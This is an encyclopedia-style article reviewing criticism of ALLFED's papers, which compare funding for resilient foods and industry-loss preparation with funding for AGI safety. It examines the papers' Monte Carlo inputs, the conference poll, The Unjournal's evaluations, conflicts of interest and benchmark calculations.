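# Criticism and reception of Ross Tieman and ALLFED's comparisons of catastrophe resilience with AGI safety

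## What ALLFED claimed and why it chose AGI safety for comparison

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a nonprofit that researches how to feed people after a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that darkens the sky or a solar storm that destroys electricity grids. In two papers, published in 2021 and 2022, David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce argued that an extra dollar spent preparing for such disasters probably does more for humanity's long-term future than an extra dollar spent on AGI safety. AGI safety is the work of keeping artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all human tasks) from causing a catastrophe. The papers' natural audience was the effective altruism movement, whose members look for where money and effort do the most good and often rank AI among the gravest dangers. There are few published responses to the papers.

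Denkenberger, an engineer, founded ALLFED in 2017 with Ray Taylor, who had worked on disaster response as a medic in Madagascar. According to ALLFED's *Our history*, Taylor got in touch after the publication of *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book by Denkenberger and Pearce. A profile in the newspaper Westword, *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*, put the staff at 26 people, working remotely around the world. ALLFED says it aims to find and pilot foods for a catastrophe and to help governments use them.

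Tieman, a researcher at ALLFED, co-wrote two papers that compare catastrophe resilience with AGI safety. Denkenberger is the first author of both. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021; "the industry paper") compares preparation for the loss of industry with AGI safety. Tieman, the draft's corresponding author, posted it in 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site, under the title *AGI safety and losing electricity/industry resilience cost-effectiveness*, and answered readers' questions in the comments. The headline results were the same in the draft and the published paper. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022; "the food paper") makes the same comparison for resilient foods, which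 people can produce with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms are the standard example.

### How a disaster that spares most people could still cost the future

Longtermism is the view that people living thousands or millions of years from now matter as much as people alive today. Since there could be vastly more of them, longtermists give great weight to anything that might end humanity or permanently limit what it could become.

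Losing industry is not an obvious candidate because, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge, it probably would not kill everyone. The causes they consider are an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyber attack, electromagnetic pulses from several nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, and a pandemic bad enough to keep power workers at home. Without electricity, fuel extraction would stop, and so would fertiliser production and transport. The world stores only a few months of food, so hunger and mass migration could then break up cities and most cooperation beyond the clan.

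The argument then depends on whether civilisation could recover. Survivors would have to rebuild without the easily reached fossil fuels, which their ancestors had used up, perhaps in a less stable climate than that of the last 10,000 years, and perhaps without the technical knowledge lost in the collapse. A civilisation that did not recover would eventually be exposed to another supervolcano or asteroid. The authors also argue that a catastrophe could do lasting harm without permanent collapse. The trauma might make later catastrophes such as global totalitarianism more likely, or it might worsen human values, which AGI could then lock in. The authors partly discount this last possibility, since a world without industry would build AGI much later and the bad values might have faded by then.

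One forum reader doubted the point about trauma, suggesting that survivors of a catastrophe would take more care to prevent another. Tieman replied that people struggling for food, water and shelter could hardly coordinate on global risks, and that harsh conditions might favour stable but repressive societies, especially if a dominant group kept some of the old technology. Tieman also admitted there are "a lot of unknowns" here. The reply makes the route plausible but provides no way to estimate its likelihood.

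The papers nonetheless use a single percentage to cover the harm from every route. It is the reduction in "far future potential", meaning the share of humanity's possible long-term value that a catastrophe would destroy. An early version of the food model counted only collapse without recovery, but its authors changed the measure when they noticed the other routes.

### What the money would buy

Denkenberger and colleagues' industry programme is cheap, at about $30 million, because it is a backup plan for losing the grid rather than an attempt to protect it. Hardening the American grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and hardening the world's would cost about $100 billion. About $5 million of the programme's budget would pay for ten shortwave radio stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers with their own power, each able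 to print instructions through a laptop. By their mapping, 80% of the world's people would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor transport. The first message would tell people that a plan exists and that they don't need to panic.

The instructions themselves come next, and cover how to make water safe, build a wood-burning stove, make hand tools from scrap, and convert a car so that a horse or an ox can pull it. The authors want to test the instructions on untrained people and rewrite any that fail. The remaining money would pay for government plans, above all for deciding where city dwellers should go and negotiating agreements to let them go there.

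The food programme is mostly research and planning, and would cost around $100 million in one version of the model and $40 million in the other. It addresses catastrophes that block sunlight for years, chiefly through smoke from a full-scale nuclear war, and shocks that cut the world's harvest by a tenth. Industry would mostly survive these, so the list of foods is longer: seaweed, sugar from wood fibre, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and crops in simple tropical greenhouses. Among other things, the money would pay for a plan to convert factories that make bacterial protein for fish feed so that they could make food for people.

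### Why AGI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues made the comparison partly because few donors can judge whether a trillionth of humanity's potential is a good return on a dollar, so a cause donors already know gives them a reference point. They chose AGI safety because existential risk researchers, who study threats of extinction or unrecoverable collapse, widely regard AGI as the greatest of those threats, and because it received more money than any other such risk from the philanthropies associated with that field. A programme that matches AGI safety therefore has a strong claim to be funded alongside it, much stronger than if it had only beaten asteroid defence.

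Denkenberger and colleagues go somewhat further in the food paper, reasoning that resilient foods "could be the highest priority" if they prove more cost-effective than AGI safety. ALLFED's web summary of that work by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) says resilient foods "should be a top priority". Both papers also make the more modest argument that resilience can deserve funding even if it is less cost-effective than AGI safety, since donors already fund work on asteroids and engineered pandemics, for which the available estimates show lower returns than for resilience (though the pandemic estimate was deliberately conservative).

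ALLFED's argument depends mostly on neglect. It estimates that less than $100,000, mostly in volunteer time, has been spent directly on surviving a loss of industry and less than $1 million on resilient foods, compared with an expected $3 billion for AGI safety. In a field with so little funding, the best opportunities are still available. Protein companies and disaster agencies do not plan for global catastrophes, so the factory-conversion plan might never exist without a donor. ALLFED sees no comparable gap in AGI safety that would remain after the committed billions are spent.

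Timing strengthens the case because a grid could fail or a nuclear war begin this year, and a funder could quickly hire people who already have much of the relevant expertise, such as biofuel engineers who know how to turn fibre into sugar. The authors therefore want most of the money spent within a few years. They note in the food paper that this would mean spending more on resilient foods than on AGI safety in the near term, since AGI safety was then receiving about $10 million a year by their estimate.

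In the 2019 draft, Denkenberger and colleagues concede that "AGI safety is more important and more total money should be spent on it", and both published papers repeat that AGI is the larger risk. Their claim is about marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar. A small, neglected problem can rank above a larger one on that measure.

### How the model works

Each paper rests on a Monte Carlo model, a calculation repeated thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. Each run draws a yearly probability of the catastrophe, the share of far-future potential it would destroy, the fraction of that loss that preparation would prevent, how many years the preparation would last, and its cost. Multiplying the first four and dividing by the cost gives the potential saved per dollar. A separate part of the model, adapted from earlier work by other effective altruists,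 does the same for AGI safety. The authors report their confidence as the share of runs in which resilience saves more potential per dollar than AGI safety.

The industry paper uses two sets of inputs. Model 1 draws on Denkenberger's judgement and a conference poll, while Sandberg filled in Model 2. Model 2's averages put the yearly chance of losing industry worldwide at 0.09%, or 1.8% over 20 years. If the loss would destroy 7% of far future potential, and preparation would prevent 3% of that damage, the $50 million programme saves about 0.004% of humanity's potential, or a little under one trillionth per dollar. Model 1's averages give a result about 200 times higher. The gap is wider in the full calculation, which also includes smaller catastrophes that disable a tenth of industry.

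This yields the value of an average dollar. To estimate the value of the next dollar, the authors assume logarithmic returns, meaning that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If spending so far is $100,000 and the programme ends at $30 million, the next dollar is worth 300 times as much as the final one. The average dollar over that range is worth about 5.7 times the final one, 5.7 being the natural logarithm of 300. The next dollar is therefore worth 300 divided by 5.7, or roughly 50 times the average.

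This makes some sense, because the first dollars would go on collecting existing instructions for making farm tools and giving them to governments and owners of unplugged radios, which costs almost nothing. But the factor of 50 depends heavily on the starting figure. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that others have spent what could be tens of millions of dollars on relevant work, such as low-industry farming and open blueprints for basic machines, but they leave it out when valuing today's dollar. If they had counted even $10 million of it, today's dollar would be worth only two or three times the average.

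### The results

The table gives the ratio of resilience's average cost-effectiveness to that of AGI safety, with the confidence in brackets. "Next dollar" means the next dollar at the time of writing.

| Model and size of programme | Last dollar | Average dollar | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, Model 1 ($30 million) | 20 (88%) | 100 (95%) | 5,000 (99+%) |
| Industry, Model 2 ($50 million) | 0.05 (50%) | 0.2 (76%) | 20 (99%) |
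| Food, S model ($100 million) | 6 (84%) | 20 (92%) | 400 (98%) |
| Food, E model ($40 million) | 3 to 4 (93%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (99%) |

In Model 2, resilience beats AGI safety in 76% of the runs, yet on average a dollar spent on it does only a fifth as much good. This is because the AGI safety estimates are spread much more widely, so a few runs in which safety research is enormously valuable outweigh all the others. The top of the AGI safety range is about 600 times the bottom, compared with 80 times for Model 2's resilience estimates. Suppose a resilience dollar yields 4 units of good in every run, while an AGI safety dollar yields 1 unit in three runs out of four and 80 in the fourth. Resilience wins three-quarters of the time, but AGI safety averages almost 21 units, so resilience does about 0.2 times as much good on average.

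Denkenberger and colleagues trust the confidence figures more because the ratios vary greatly with the width of the guessed ranges, which is a fair concern. But a donor who wants to do the most expected good must consider how much is at stake in each run as well as how often each side wins, and for that donor Model 2 supports a much smaller programme than the one proposed. If the next dollar is 20 times as good as AGI safety when total spending is $100,000, and its value is inversely proportional to the total, the advantage is gone at about $2 million. Denkenberger and colleagues call the full $50 million "competitive" with AGI safety, which fits the 50% confidence for its last dollar but not the ratio of 0.05. If $10 million of earlier spending by others is counted, Model 2's averages favour AGI safety from the first dollar.

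The same calculation with Model 1 puts the crossing point above $500 million. The two versions of the model, written by colleagues, give spending levels that differ more than two-hundredfold, even though both give 99% confidence in the next dollar.

The food paper's two models are closer together. The S model draws on a survey of risk researchers and the E model on Sandberg's judgement. By the same reckoning, resilient foods keep their lead up to $400 million or more in the S model and a little over $100 million in the E model. Both sums cover the proposed programme, so the case for resilient foods is the stronger of the two by the papers' own estimates. The confidence figures in the table match the published abstract of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), which gives 84% for the last dollar and 98% for the next in the S model, and 93% and 99%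 in the E model. The preprint's abstract has slightly higher figures, 86% and 99% for the S model and 95% and 99% for the E model, which still appear on ALLFED's website.

To test how much the next-dollar result depended on any one guess, the authors moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety came out ahead on average. This took seven changes in Model 1, four in Model 2, three in the S model and five in the E model. On this basis they call the conclusion robust, but only within the ranges they had chosen. In both papers they warn that doubts about the models themselves should lower the reported confidence. In the food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues consider the difficulty of predicting the far future a larger source of uncertainty than anything the model measures, but they do not estimate how far below 99% it should lower a reader's confidence.

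## Objections to the probabilities and to the authors' part in supplying them

Global industry has never failed, so there is no record of how often it might fail, how much harm that would do or how far preparation would help. The authors had to rely on judgement for nearly every input, and those judgements differ widely between the industry paper's two models. The table gives the average inputs for a global loss of industry. The last column shows how many times more favourable to resilience the Model 1 figure is than the other model's.

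| Average input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of global loss per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 3.3 |
| Years that preparation lasts | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Share of far future potential lost | 16% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% | 13 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | 1.7 |
| Potential saved per dollar | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | about 200 |

The bottom row is simplified. It combines the averages directly, while the full model also counts smaller disasters and allows for ALLFED's work so far. The largest gap is over how much good the preparation would do, while the chance of disaster accounts for only about a threefold difference.

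There is little evidence for even the probability of a disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no numerical estimates for a global cyber attack, several electromagnetic pulses at once or a pandemic bad enough to halt industry. Their only physical evidence comes from extreme solar flares that may have struck in the first millennium, which suggest a rate of about 0.1% a year. Estimates for solar storms also conflict. For a storm like the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines, one study they cite gives 0.033% a year, while another expects such storms more than once a century, at least 30 times as often. Sandberg's range for losing industry worldwide, from every cause, is only 0.05% to 0.15% a year, which is narrow for a risk so poorly understood.

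### The conference poll

Two of Model 1's inputs, the share of potential lost and the share of that loss averted, come from a poll at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. After a presentation, the audience estimated how much of humanity's potential a global loss of industry would destroy, first with current preparation and then after about $30 million of spending. Denkenberger and colleagues give the number of respondents only in an appendix, but they say that "likely one of them" would have put the loss above 40% if respondents could have chosen any number, which suggests a small group.

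Respondents chose between four bands: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. The authors recorded each answer as roughly the geometric mean of its band, so the half of respondents who chose the top band each counted as 30%. The 5th percentile of the recorded answers is 3%, so nearly all the others must have chosen 1% to 10%. The average of respondents' actual estimates could therefore have been anywhere from about 5% to 55%, and the model's 16% depends a good deal on how the authors converted bands to single numbers.

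The bands distort the second input even more. Someone who thought preparation would cut the loss from 60% to 20% would have chosen the top band both times, and the poll would have recorded no benefit. Someone who expected a cut from 11% to 9% would have moved down a band, which the poll would have recorded as a fall from 30% to 3%. The 40% average for harm averted comes from answers like these, and the two models differ more on it than on any other input for a global loss of industry.

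Denkenberger put similar questions to small groups at a London workshop the same year, about a disaster that disabled roughly a tenth of industry. After hearing what $30 million might buy, two groups raised doubts that a poll with four bands could not record. One doubted that people would be able or willing to follow the instructions, and the other calculated that the budget came to about ten pence per American.

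When a reader of the 2019 forum post asked where the estimates came from, Tieman described the poll as "a survey of existential risk researchers". The paper describes a poll of a conference audience that included many people with knowledge of existential risk. Tieman pasted that description directly below his answer, so he was imprecise but concealed nothing. Still, his wording makes the poll sound more authoritative than it was. Another reader was unsure how a loss of far future potential related to existential risk, and some of the conference audience may have had the same difficulty with the question.

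### Whose confidence is 99%?

In the forum thread, one commenter objected to the draft's statement that "it can be said with 99%-100% confidence" that the next dollar does more good if spent on industrial resilience than on AGI safety. The commenter said it would be "crazy" to really hold such confidence, and asked the authors not to state it if they did not mean it. An author replied that the software had rounded the figure up to 100%, and offered to call it a model result. The commenter accepted this, and in the published paper Denkenberger and colleagues attribute the confidence to "the models".

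The change matters because the percentage does not account for the possibility that the authors' ranges are wrong. ALLFED does not always make this distinction. In their web summary of the food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues still give "a confidence of at least 84%" without mentioning a model.

### The Unjournal's evaluation

The most detailed criticism concerns the food paper and comes from The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes open evaluations of research papers. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* announced this as the organisation's first evaluation. Three evaluators gave the paper overall ratings out of 100, which Taylor (2023) summarised in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40, Anca Hanea (2023) gave it 80 in *Evaluation 2*, and Scott Janzwood (2023) gave it 65 in *Evaluation 3*.

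Bates, Hanea and Janzwood all rated the subject highly relevant to global priorities, with scores of 80 or more. Bates gave the methods 50 and Hanea gave them 70, while Janzwood, a political scientist, said he was not qualified to rate them. Hanea's higher score carries some weight because she specialises in obtaining probability estimates from experts, though she found the paper's validity and robustness hard to assess.

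Bates accepted what seemed to be the paper's main point, that fragile food supplies belong among the existential risks, but objected to the numbers. The S model relies on a survey of risk researchers that drew eight responses, two of them from the paper's own authors. The figure labelled as the 5th percentile is the lowest of the eight, which is nearer the 13th. At least two other important inputs came from earlier papers by Denkenberger and Pearce rather than from the survey. Bates distinguished the uncertainty of predicting the far future, which nobody can do much about, from the uncertainty that the authors could have reduced by surveying more people.

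The E model relies on even fewer respondents. Bates called it another survey "with an n of 1", because the only respondent was Sandberg, a co-author. Sandberg is an authority on existential risk, but some of the inputs concern agricultural research, and an agricultural economist might have been better placed to estimate those. Bates therefore would not treat the agreement between the two models as confirmation of either.

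The authors had called their result robust because AGI safety came out ahead only when several inputs were pessimistic at once. Bates thought this was a clever way to present the result, but objected that the authors varied each input only within its stated range. In the food paper, for example, the yearly chance of nuclear war averages 0.7%, and the sensitivity test goes no lower than about 0.005%. If even one range should be wider, fewer pessimistic inputs might be enough to put AGI safety ahead.

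The industry paper used the same test, and its Model 2 shows the problem. In that model, the authors lowered the yearly chance of disaster from 0.09% to 0.05%, the life of the preparations from 20 years to 5, and the share of harm averted from 3% to 1%. Together these changes cut the benefit about 20-fold, which is also the factor by which the next dollar spent on preparations outperforms one spent on AGI safety. A single input that was 20 times too high would overstate the benefit by the same amount. An error of that size is plausible, since the paper's two estimates of the harm averted already differ 13-fold. The fourth change was to the cost, which the published table lists as $5 million, the low end of the range, apparently by mistake.

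The number of changes is also a poor guide to how well anyone knows the inputs. Reversing the averages in Model 1 took seven changes, but three concern only the smaller disasters, which Sandberg's model had already rated as much less important. Denkenberger and colleagues did not vary the AGI safety inputs in either model. They also acknowledge that it would take fewer changes to bring the confidence figures below 50% than to reverse the averages.

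Respondents to the food survey estimated what a whole $100 million programme would achieve. The authors then divided that benefit among the dollars by assuming logarithmic returns, which made the earliest dollars worth the most. Bates saw no reason to expect this pattern. If the money pays for an invention, the early dollars might achieve nothing until the invention works. The authors had also tried no other curve. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, and that they had recently made progress in identifying the most promising foods.

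The reply is reasonable as a description of research, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on the curve. If every dollar did equal good, the next dollar would be worth no more than the average one. Resilient foods would still lead in both models of the food paper, but AGI safety would lead by five to one on average in the industry paper's Model 2.

**Discounting.** Economists usually give costs and benefits less weight the later they arrive, but Bates found that the authors had not discounted them. Longtermists object to valuing people's welfare less merely because they live later. Bates pointed out that this objection applies to only one component of a discount rate, and thought most economics editors would reject a paper that looked so far ahead without exploring discounting. The authors agreed that this would be valuable future work.

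Discounting would probably change the comparison less than the totals, since it would also reduce the value of AGI safety. It could still affect the comparison, because Sandberg assumes that food preparations stay useful for 30 to 150 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, protection spread evenly over 75 years would be worth about 60% less. Even if AGI safety lost no value, this would considerably reduce the tenfold average lead that the E model gives food preparations, but not eliminate it.

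Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. To Bates, the budget seemed to cover inventing the foods and a little training, but not raw materials or spreading the knowledge, and the model seemed to assume that distribution would survive the war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the figure covers only research and planning before a disaster. They conceded that it was "likely low" and said they had since revised it upwards, but gave no new number.

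In the food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues compare the work to running one of the 15 centres of CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research, at $20 million to $50 million a year. At that rate, the E model's $40 million would last one or two years. But the cost estimate would have to be about ten times too low to erase the average lead in the E model, and about twenty times too low in the S model. The authors could also point to an error in the other direction, because their estimate of the chance of nuclear war leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China.

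Hanea objected that the authors had varied the numbers in the model but never its structure, so nobody could tell whether another plausible structure would give the same answer. Better inputs would not solve this problem. The authors replied that the structure had replaced a narrower one, which explains its origin but doesn't test it. Hanea also asked whether the food and AGI calculations were independent. The authors said they were not, because a nuclear war might, for instance, destroy chip factories or increase the pressure to use autonomous systems. They had assumed independence for simplicity.

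Janzwood's main concern was how outsiders would read the results. A policymaker might assume that a figure such as 84% came from experiments or historical frequencies, so he suggested also offering a verbal version, such as "high confidence". This would be easier to read, but it would also make it easier to mistake a model's output for someone's considered belief, which the forum commenter had objected to.

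### What carries over to the industry paper

The Unjournal did not evaluate the industry paper, but Bates's complaint about the survey applies to it directly. Model 1 needs an estimate of how much far future potential would be lost if a tenth of industry failed. The conference poll had not asked about this, so Denkenberger and colleagues took an average of 13% from the food survey, where the question concerned a 10% shortfall in food. Sandberg's range implies an average of about 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. (The text gives 0.4%, which lies above the top of that range and is probably a slip.)

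Roughly 70% of Model 1's expected benefit depends on this borrowed number, which comes from a handful of answers to a question about food. In Model 1, such a disaster has a 3% chance of occurring each year, and preparation is assumed to avert 12% of the harm. Multiplying the averages as before gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, more than twice the return from preparing for a global loss.

The objections to logarithmic returns, zero discounting and the untested structure apply to both papers. So does the objection to relying on one co-author, since Model 2 is Sandberg's alone. The objection to the cost applies more strongly to Model 1, where averting 40% of the harm for $30 million is at least as hard to believe as the figure that troubled Bates, than to Model 2, where Sandberg expected $50 million to avert only 3%. The chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia matters less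 directly in the industry paper, which uses it only as a rough guide to the likelihood of electromagnetic pulses, one of several causes of disaster.

### Conflict of interest

Three of the food paper's four authors have ties to ALLFED, which could receive some of the money they recommend spending. They disclosed this at the end of the paper, and Janzwood considered the disclosure sufficient. He argued that such "self-advocacy" is common and hard to avoid, because the people who know enough to analyse a neglected subject in depth often depend on it for funding. Janzwood also declared his own tie to Sandberg, a friend and former colleague who sat on his doctoral committee.

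Bates suspected that Sandberg had seen the survey results before choosing the E model's inputs and might have wanted the two to agree. The authors answered that they had not shown him the S model's inputs, but accepted that in such a small field everyone may have started from the same few well-known estimates. In both papers they also point out that two of the four had published on AGI safety. This makes it less likely that they were ignorant of the rival cause, but does not address ALLFED's financial interest.

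A conflict of interest is a reason to check for distortion, but it does not prove any. One check is to compare the insiders' inputs with the outsiders'. In the industry paper, Sandberg's inputs were far less favourable to ALLFED than the conference audience's, and for the full programme his inputs favour AGI safety on average. The authors published both sets, which would be surprising if they had adjusted the inputs to agree. But the audience had just heard a presentation, so its answers are not a clean measure of outsiders' views.

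Bates also suggested rerunning the S model without the answers from authors and other ALLFED researchers. *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) reports no such rerun. If all eight people answered the question that produced the number Model 1 borrowed, with an average of 13% and a highest answer of 40%, leaving out the authors' two answers would give an average between 4% and 17%. Even 4% would cut Model 1's expected benefit only by about half, which is small compared with an average lead of a hundredfold.

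For a global loss of industry, the chance of disaster, lifetime of preparations and cost that Denkenberger chose for Model 1 are together about seven times more favourable to resilience than Sandberg's. Bias could produce a gap of that size, but so could honest disagreement, since published estimates for a single kind of solar storm differ 30-fold. Someone without a stake in ALLFED would have to supply new inputs to tell which it was. In their reply to The Unjournal, Denkenberger and colleagues said they hoped outside researchers would take up the assumptions the evaluators had questioned.

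## Objections to AGI safety as the benchmark

Both papers report their main results as ratios to AGI safety, so a mistake about AGI safety distorts them as much as a mistake about food or radios would. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted the AGI safety half of the comparison from a 2017 model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared charities. The model estimated the value of donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Denkenberger's team also used work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An earlier analysis of ALLFED's foods, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, had already used such a model.

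The authors raised the assumed cost of a researcher, replaced some of the probability distributions, dropped one calculation method, and estimated the value of an additional researcher rather than an average one. Together these changes roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety, making it harder for resilience to beat. They also widened the uncertainty considerably, because the remaining method was much less certain than the one dropped.

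### How the papers value AGI safety

In the food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues first estimate how much of humanity's potential AGI threatens. They multiply the total existential risk over the next century (16% on average) by the share that comes from AGI (26%), which gives about 4%. They also use a direct estimate of 8%. They give the first figure twice the weight of the second, so the combined risk is a little over 5%.

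They then assume that about 500 people will be working on AGI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. That comes to 0.006% for each of 500 extra researchers. Under logarithmic returns, the first extra researcher is worth 1.4 times the average. They also expect each new researcher to attract others, so hiring one eventually adds 2.3 people to the field. A career costs $6 million. Multiplying these averages gives about 2 × 10⁻¹² of humanity's potential per dollar.

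Five hundred careers at that price cost $3 billion, the total spending at which both papers estimate the value of the next dollar for AGI safety. As the authors acknowledge, the calculation favors AGI safety in one way, because it counts the work of 2.3 people but the cost of only one. Including everyone's cost would cut the value by more than half.

The industry paper's range for AGI safety, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹² per dollar. The food paper's is about twice as high. Denkenberger and colleagues did not test how sensitive the estimate was to its inputs, on the grounds that the Oxford group had already discussed the uncertainties. But that discussion came before Denkenberger and colleagues made their changes. Putting the risk from AGI at 50% instead of 5% would make the estimated value of AGI safety ten times as high, which would erase the E model's average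 lead for resilient foods and cut the S model's from twentyfold to twofold.

The E model's average for AGI safety is also odd. The model's range for resilient foods, 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, implies an average of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If that is ten times the average for AGI safety, as reported, then AGI safety must average about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is twice the top of its own range and ten times what the average inputs give. Most of the average must therefore come from fewer than one run in twenty.

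One possible source of the extreme runs is the number of researchers, which the model draws from a normal distribution with a 5th percentile of 90 and a 95th of 1,000. Some draws from a distribution this wide would land near zero, making one more researcher look extremely productive. Whatever the cause, removing the extreme runs would increase resilience's average lead. The industry paper's Model 2 shows the same pattern, so its ratio of 0.2, the main result in AGI safety's favour, is less reliable than it looks.

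### What a high ratio proves

Bates, the most critical of The Unjournal's evaluators, accepted that a programme that beats a cause worth funding is also worth funding. But a high ratio can come from either a strong case for food or a weak case for AGI safety, and Bates struggled to tell which.

Donors fund AGI safety because they believe it does a certain amount of good. A finding that resilience beats AGI safety should impress them only if the model's estimate of that good is close to their own, and Bates thought the authors should at least have shown that it was. At the bottom of the industry paper's range, a billion dollars of AGI safety work would save 0.0008% of humanity's potential. Resilience work could beat that while achieving very little, and it would still be counted as a full win in the confidence figures.

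The comparison could also hide harm. The authors left out negative outcomes because both programmes might have them and "there is no obvious reason why either would be more affected". Bates pointed out that if both did more harm than good, the less harmful one would still rank higher. Comparing each with doing nothing would reveal the net harm.

Denkenberger and colleagues allow for one harm, that governments might keep larger nuclear arsenals if they knew the world had a backup food plan. They estimate its size from the Cold War. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold, after which arsenals shrank by about 20%, enough to reduce the damage from a war by perhaps 10%. From this they infer a backup plan would lose about 1% of its benefit. The S model uses a 4% loss and the E model 0.4%, and no value in either range comes close to making the foods harmful overall.

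In their reply to The Unjournal, Denkenberger and colleagues said that they had reported absolute values as well as ratios. This answers much of the objection, since the absolute values measure the improvement over current preparation and do not depend on AGI safety. But these values cannot show harm from the foods, because the only input that can count against them is the allowance for larger arsenals.

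Bates also could not find the chance that no nuclear war occurs while the preparations last, in which case much of the money would be wasted. At the models' average rates, that chance is about 89% over the S model's 20 years and 69% over the E model's 75 years.

The food paper also includes a more familiar measure, the cost of saving a life. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $0.20 to $400 per life for preparing for a 10% food shortfall. They put the cost at $16 to $12,000 for AGI safety, and cite $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes assessed by the charity evaluator GiveWell. A donor who distrusts every estimate of AI risk could compare food preparation with global health instead, although two of the paper's authors also produced the food estimate. For the industry programme, the authors left this calculation to future work.

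Bates thought a direct comparison with AGI safety made sense only if funding one took money from the other. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they wanted to attract investment to resilient foods, not to take it from AGI safety. In the food paper, they also suggested that governments could agree to repay donors from the money saved in a disaster, which would leave more for AGI safety later.

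If the two causes have separate budgets, a donor to resilience has little reason to care how AGI safety performs. The comparison matters to a donor who funds both from one budget, because each dollar spent on food research is a dollar not spent on AGI safety. Bates said it would be premature to move money this way on the basis of the food paper alone.

### Whether companies would develop the foods anyway

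Doing nothing could be better than the authors assume, because companies might develop resilient foods without donors. The authors expect a 10% food shortfall to raise prices beyond the reach of the poor, who could then eat resilient foods. Bates reasoned that these foods would have to be cheaper to produce than the ordinary food they replaced. Anyone able to make them would earn very large profits, so companies have a reason to develop them now. Those companies would also be doing much of the work needed to prepare for a nuclear winter, since the authors assume that preparing for a small shortfall largely prepares the world for a large one.

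The authors did not answer this point in their reply, beyond their paper's statement that protein companies do not plan for global catastrophes. The profits would also be too distant for most companies to invest, since a 10% shortfall happens on average once every 33 years in the S model and once every 110 years in the E model.

Even if companies took care of the smaller shortfalls entirely, the average lead in the S model would still be about tenfold, down from twentyfold, because these shortfalls account for about half of the benefit. In the E model they account for only about 1%, so the lead would barely change. The objection is weaker against the industry programme, since a company could hardly make money from emergency radios and free instructions.

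Bates also extended the objection to logarithmic returns, arguing that if the money buys a single invention, only the last dollar matters, so there is no point in asking what the next dollar is worth. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the programme consists of separate research, planning and pilot projects.

Even when the goal is a single invention, nobody knows which dollar will complete it, so any dollar might. It is therefore reasonable to value the next dollar, but not to assume that the earliest dollars are worth the most.

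### Benchmarks that do not need the AGI model

Denkenberger and colleagues told The Unjournal that they could have used an estimate from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, as the benchmark instead if it had been available in time. Open Philanthropy had estimated that its last dollar would reduce existential risk at a rate of $200 trillion per world saved. The figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, whom Wiblin and Harris (2021) interviewed in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. It equals 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of a world per dollar, or 0.05 basis points (each 0.01% of existential risk) per billion dollars.

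The authors put their own median for resilient foods at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar. They converted this to 500 basis points per billion dollars, and so to 10,000 times the value of Open Philanthropy's last dollar. The conversion is wrong:

2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar × 10⁹ dollars = 0.2 = 20% = 2,000 basis points

Dividing by 0.05 gives a ratio of 40,000. The authors may have mixed up their two models, because the midpoint of the S model's range on a logarithmic scale is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or 600 basis points per billion. They also said that resilient foods were about 500 times as cost-effective as the highest funding threshold in the forum post they cited, *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*. That threshold is 10 basis points per billion, so the correct multiple is 200, or 50 by their own conversion.

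Correcting the first error helps ALLFED's case only slightly, because Open Philanthropy's figure is a low threshold. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* explains that the figure was a deliberately conservative estimate for research into faster responses to new pathogens. Even the lowest value in the industry paper's range for AGI safety, 0.08 basis points per billion, is above it. The post also lists thresholds from five individuals, between 1 and 10 basis points, and the median of those five and Open Philanthropy's is 2.17.

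Denkenberger commented that the individuals were describing what they would fund now, while Open Philanthropy was describing the last dollar it would spend. He argued that the lower threshold was right for urgent risks such as nuclear war, because a project that will eventually get funded does more good if it starts sooner. The post's author thought Open Philanthropy's figure was low mostly because it was an underestimate.

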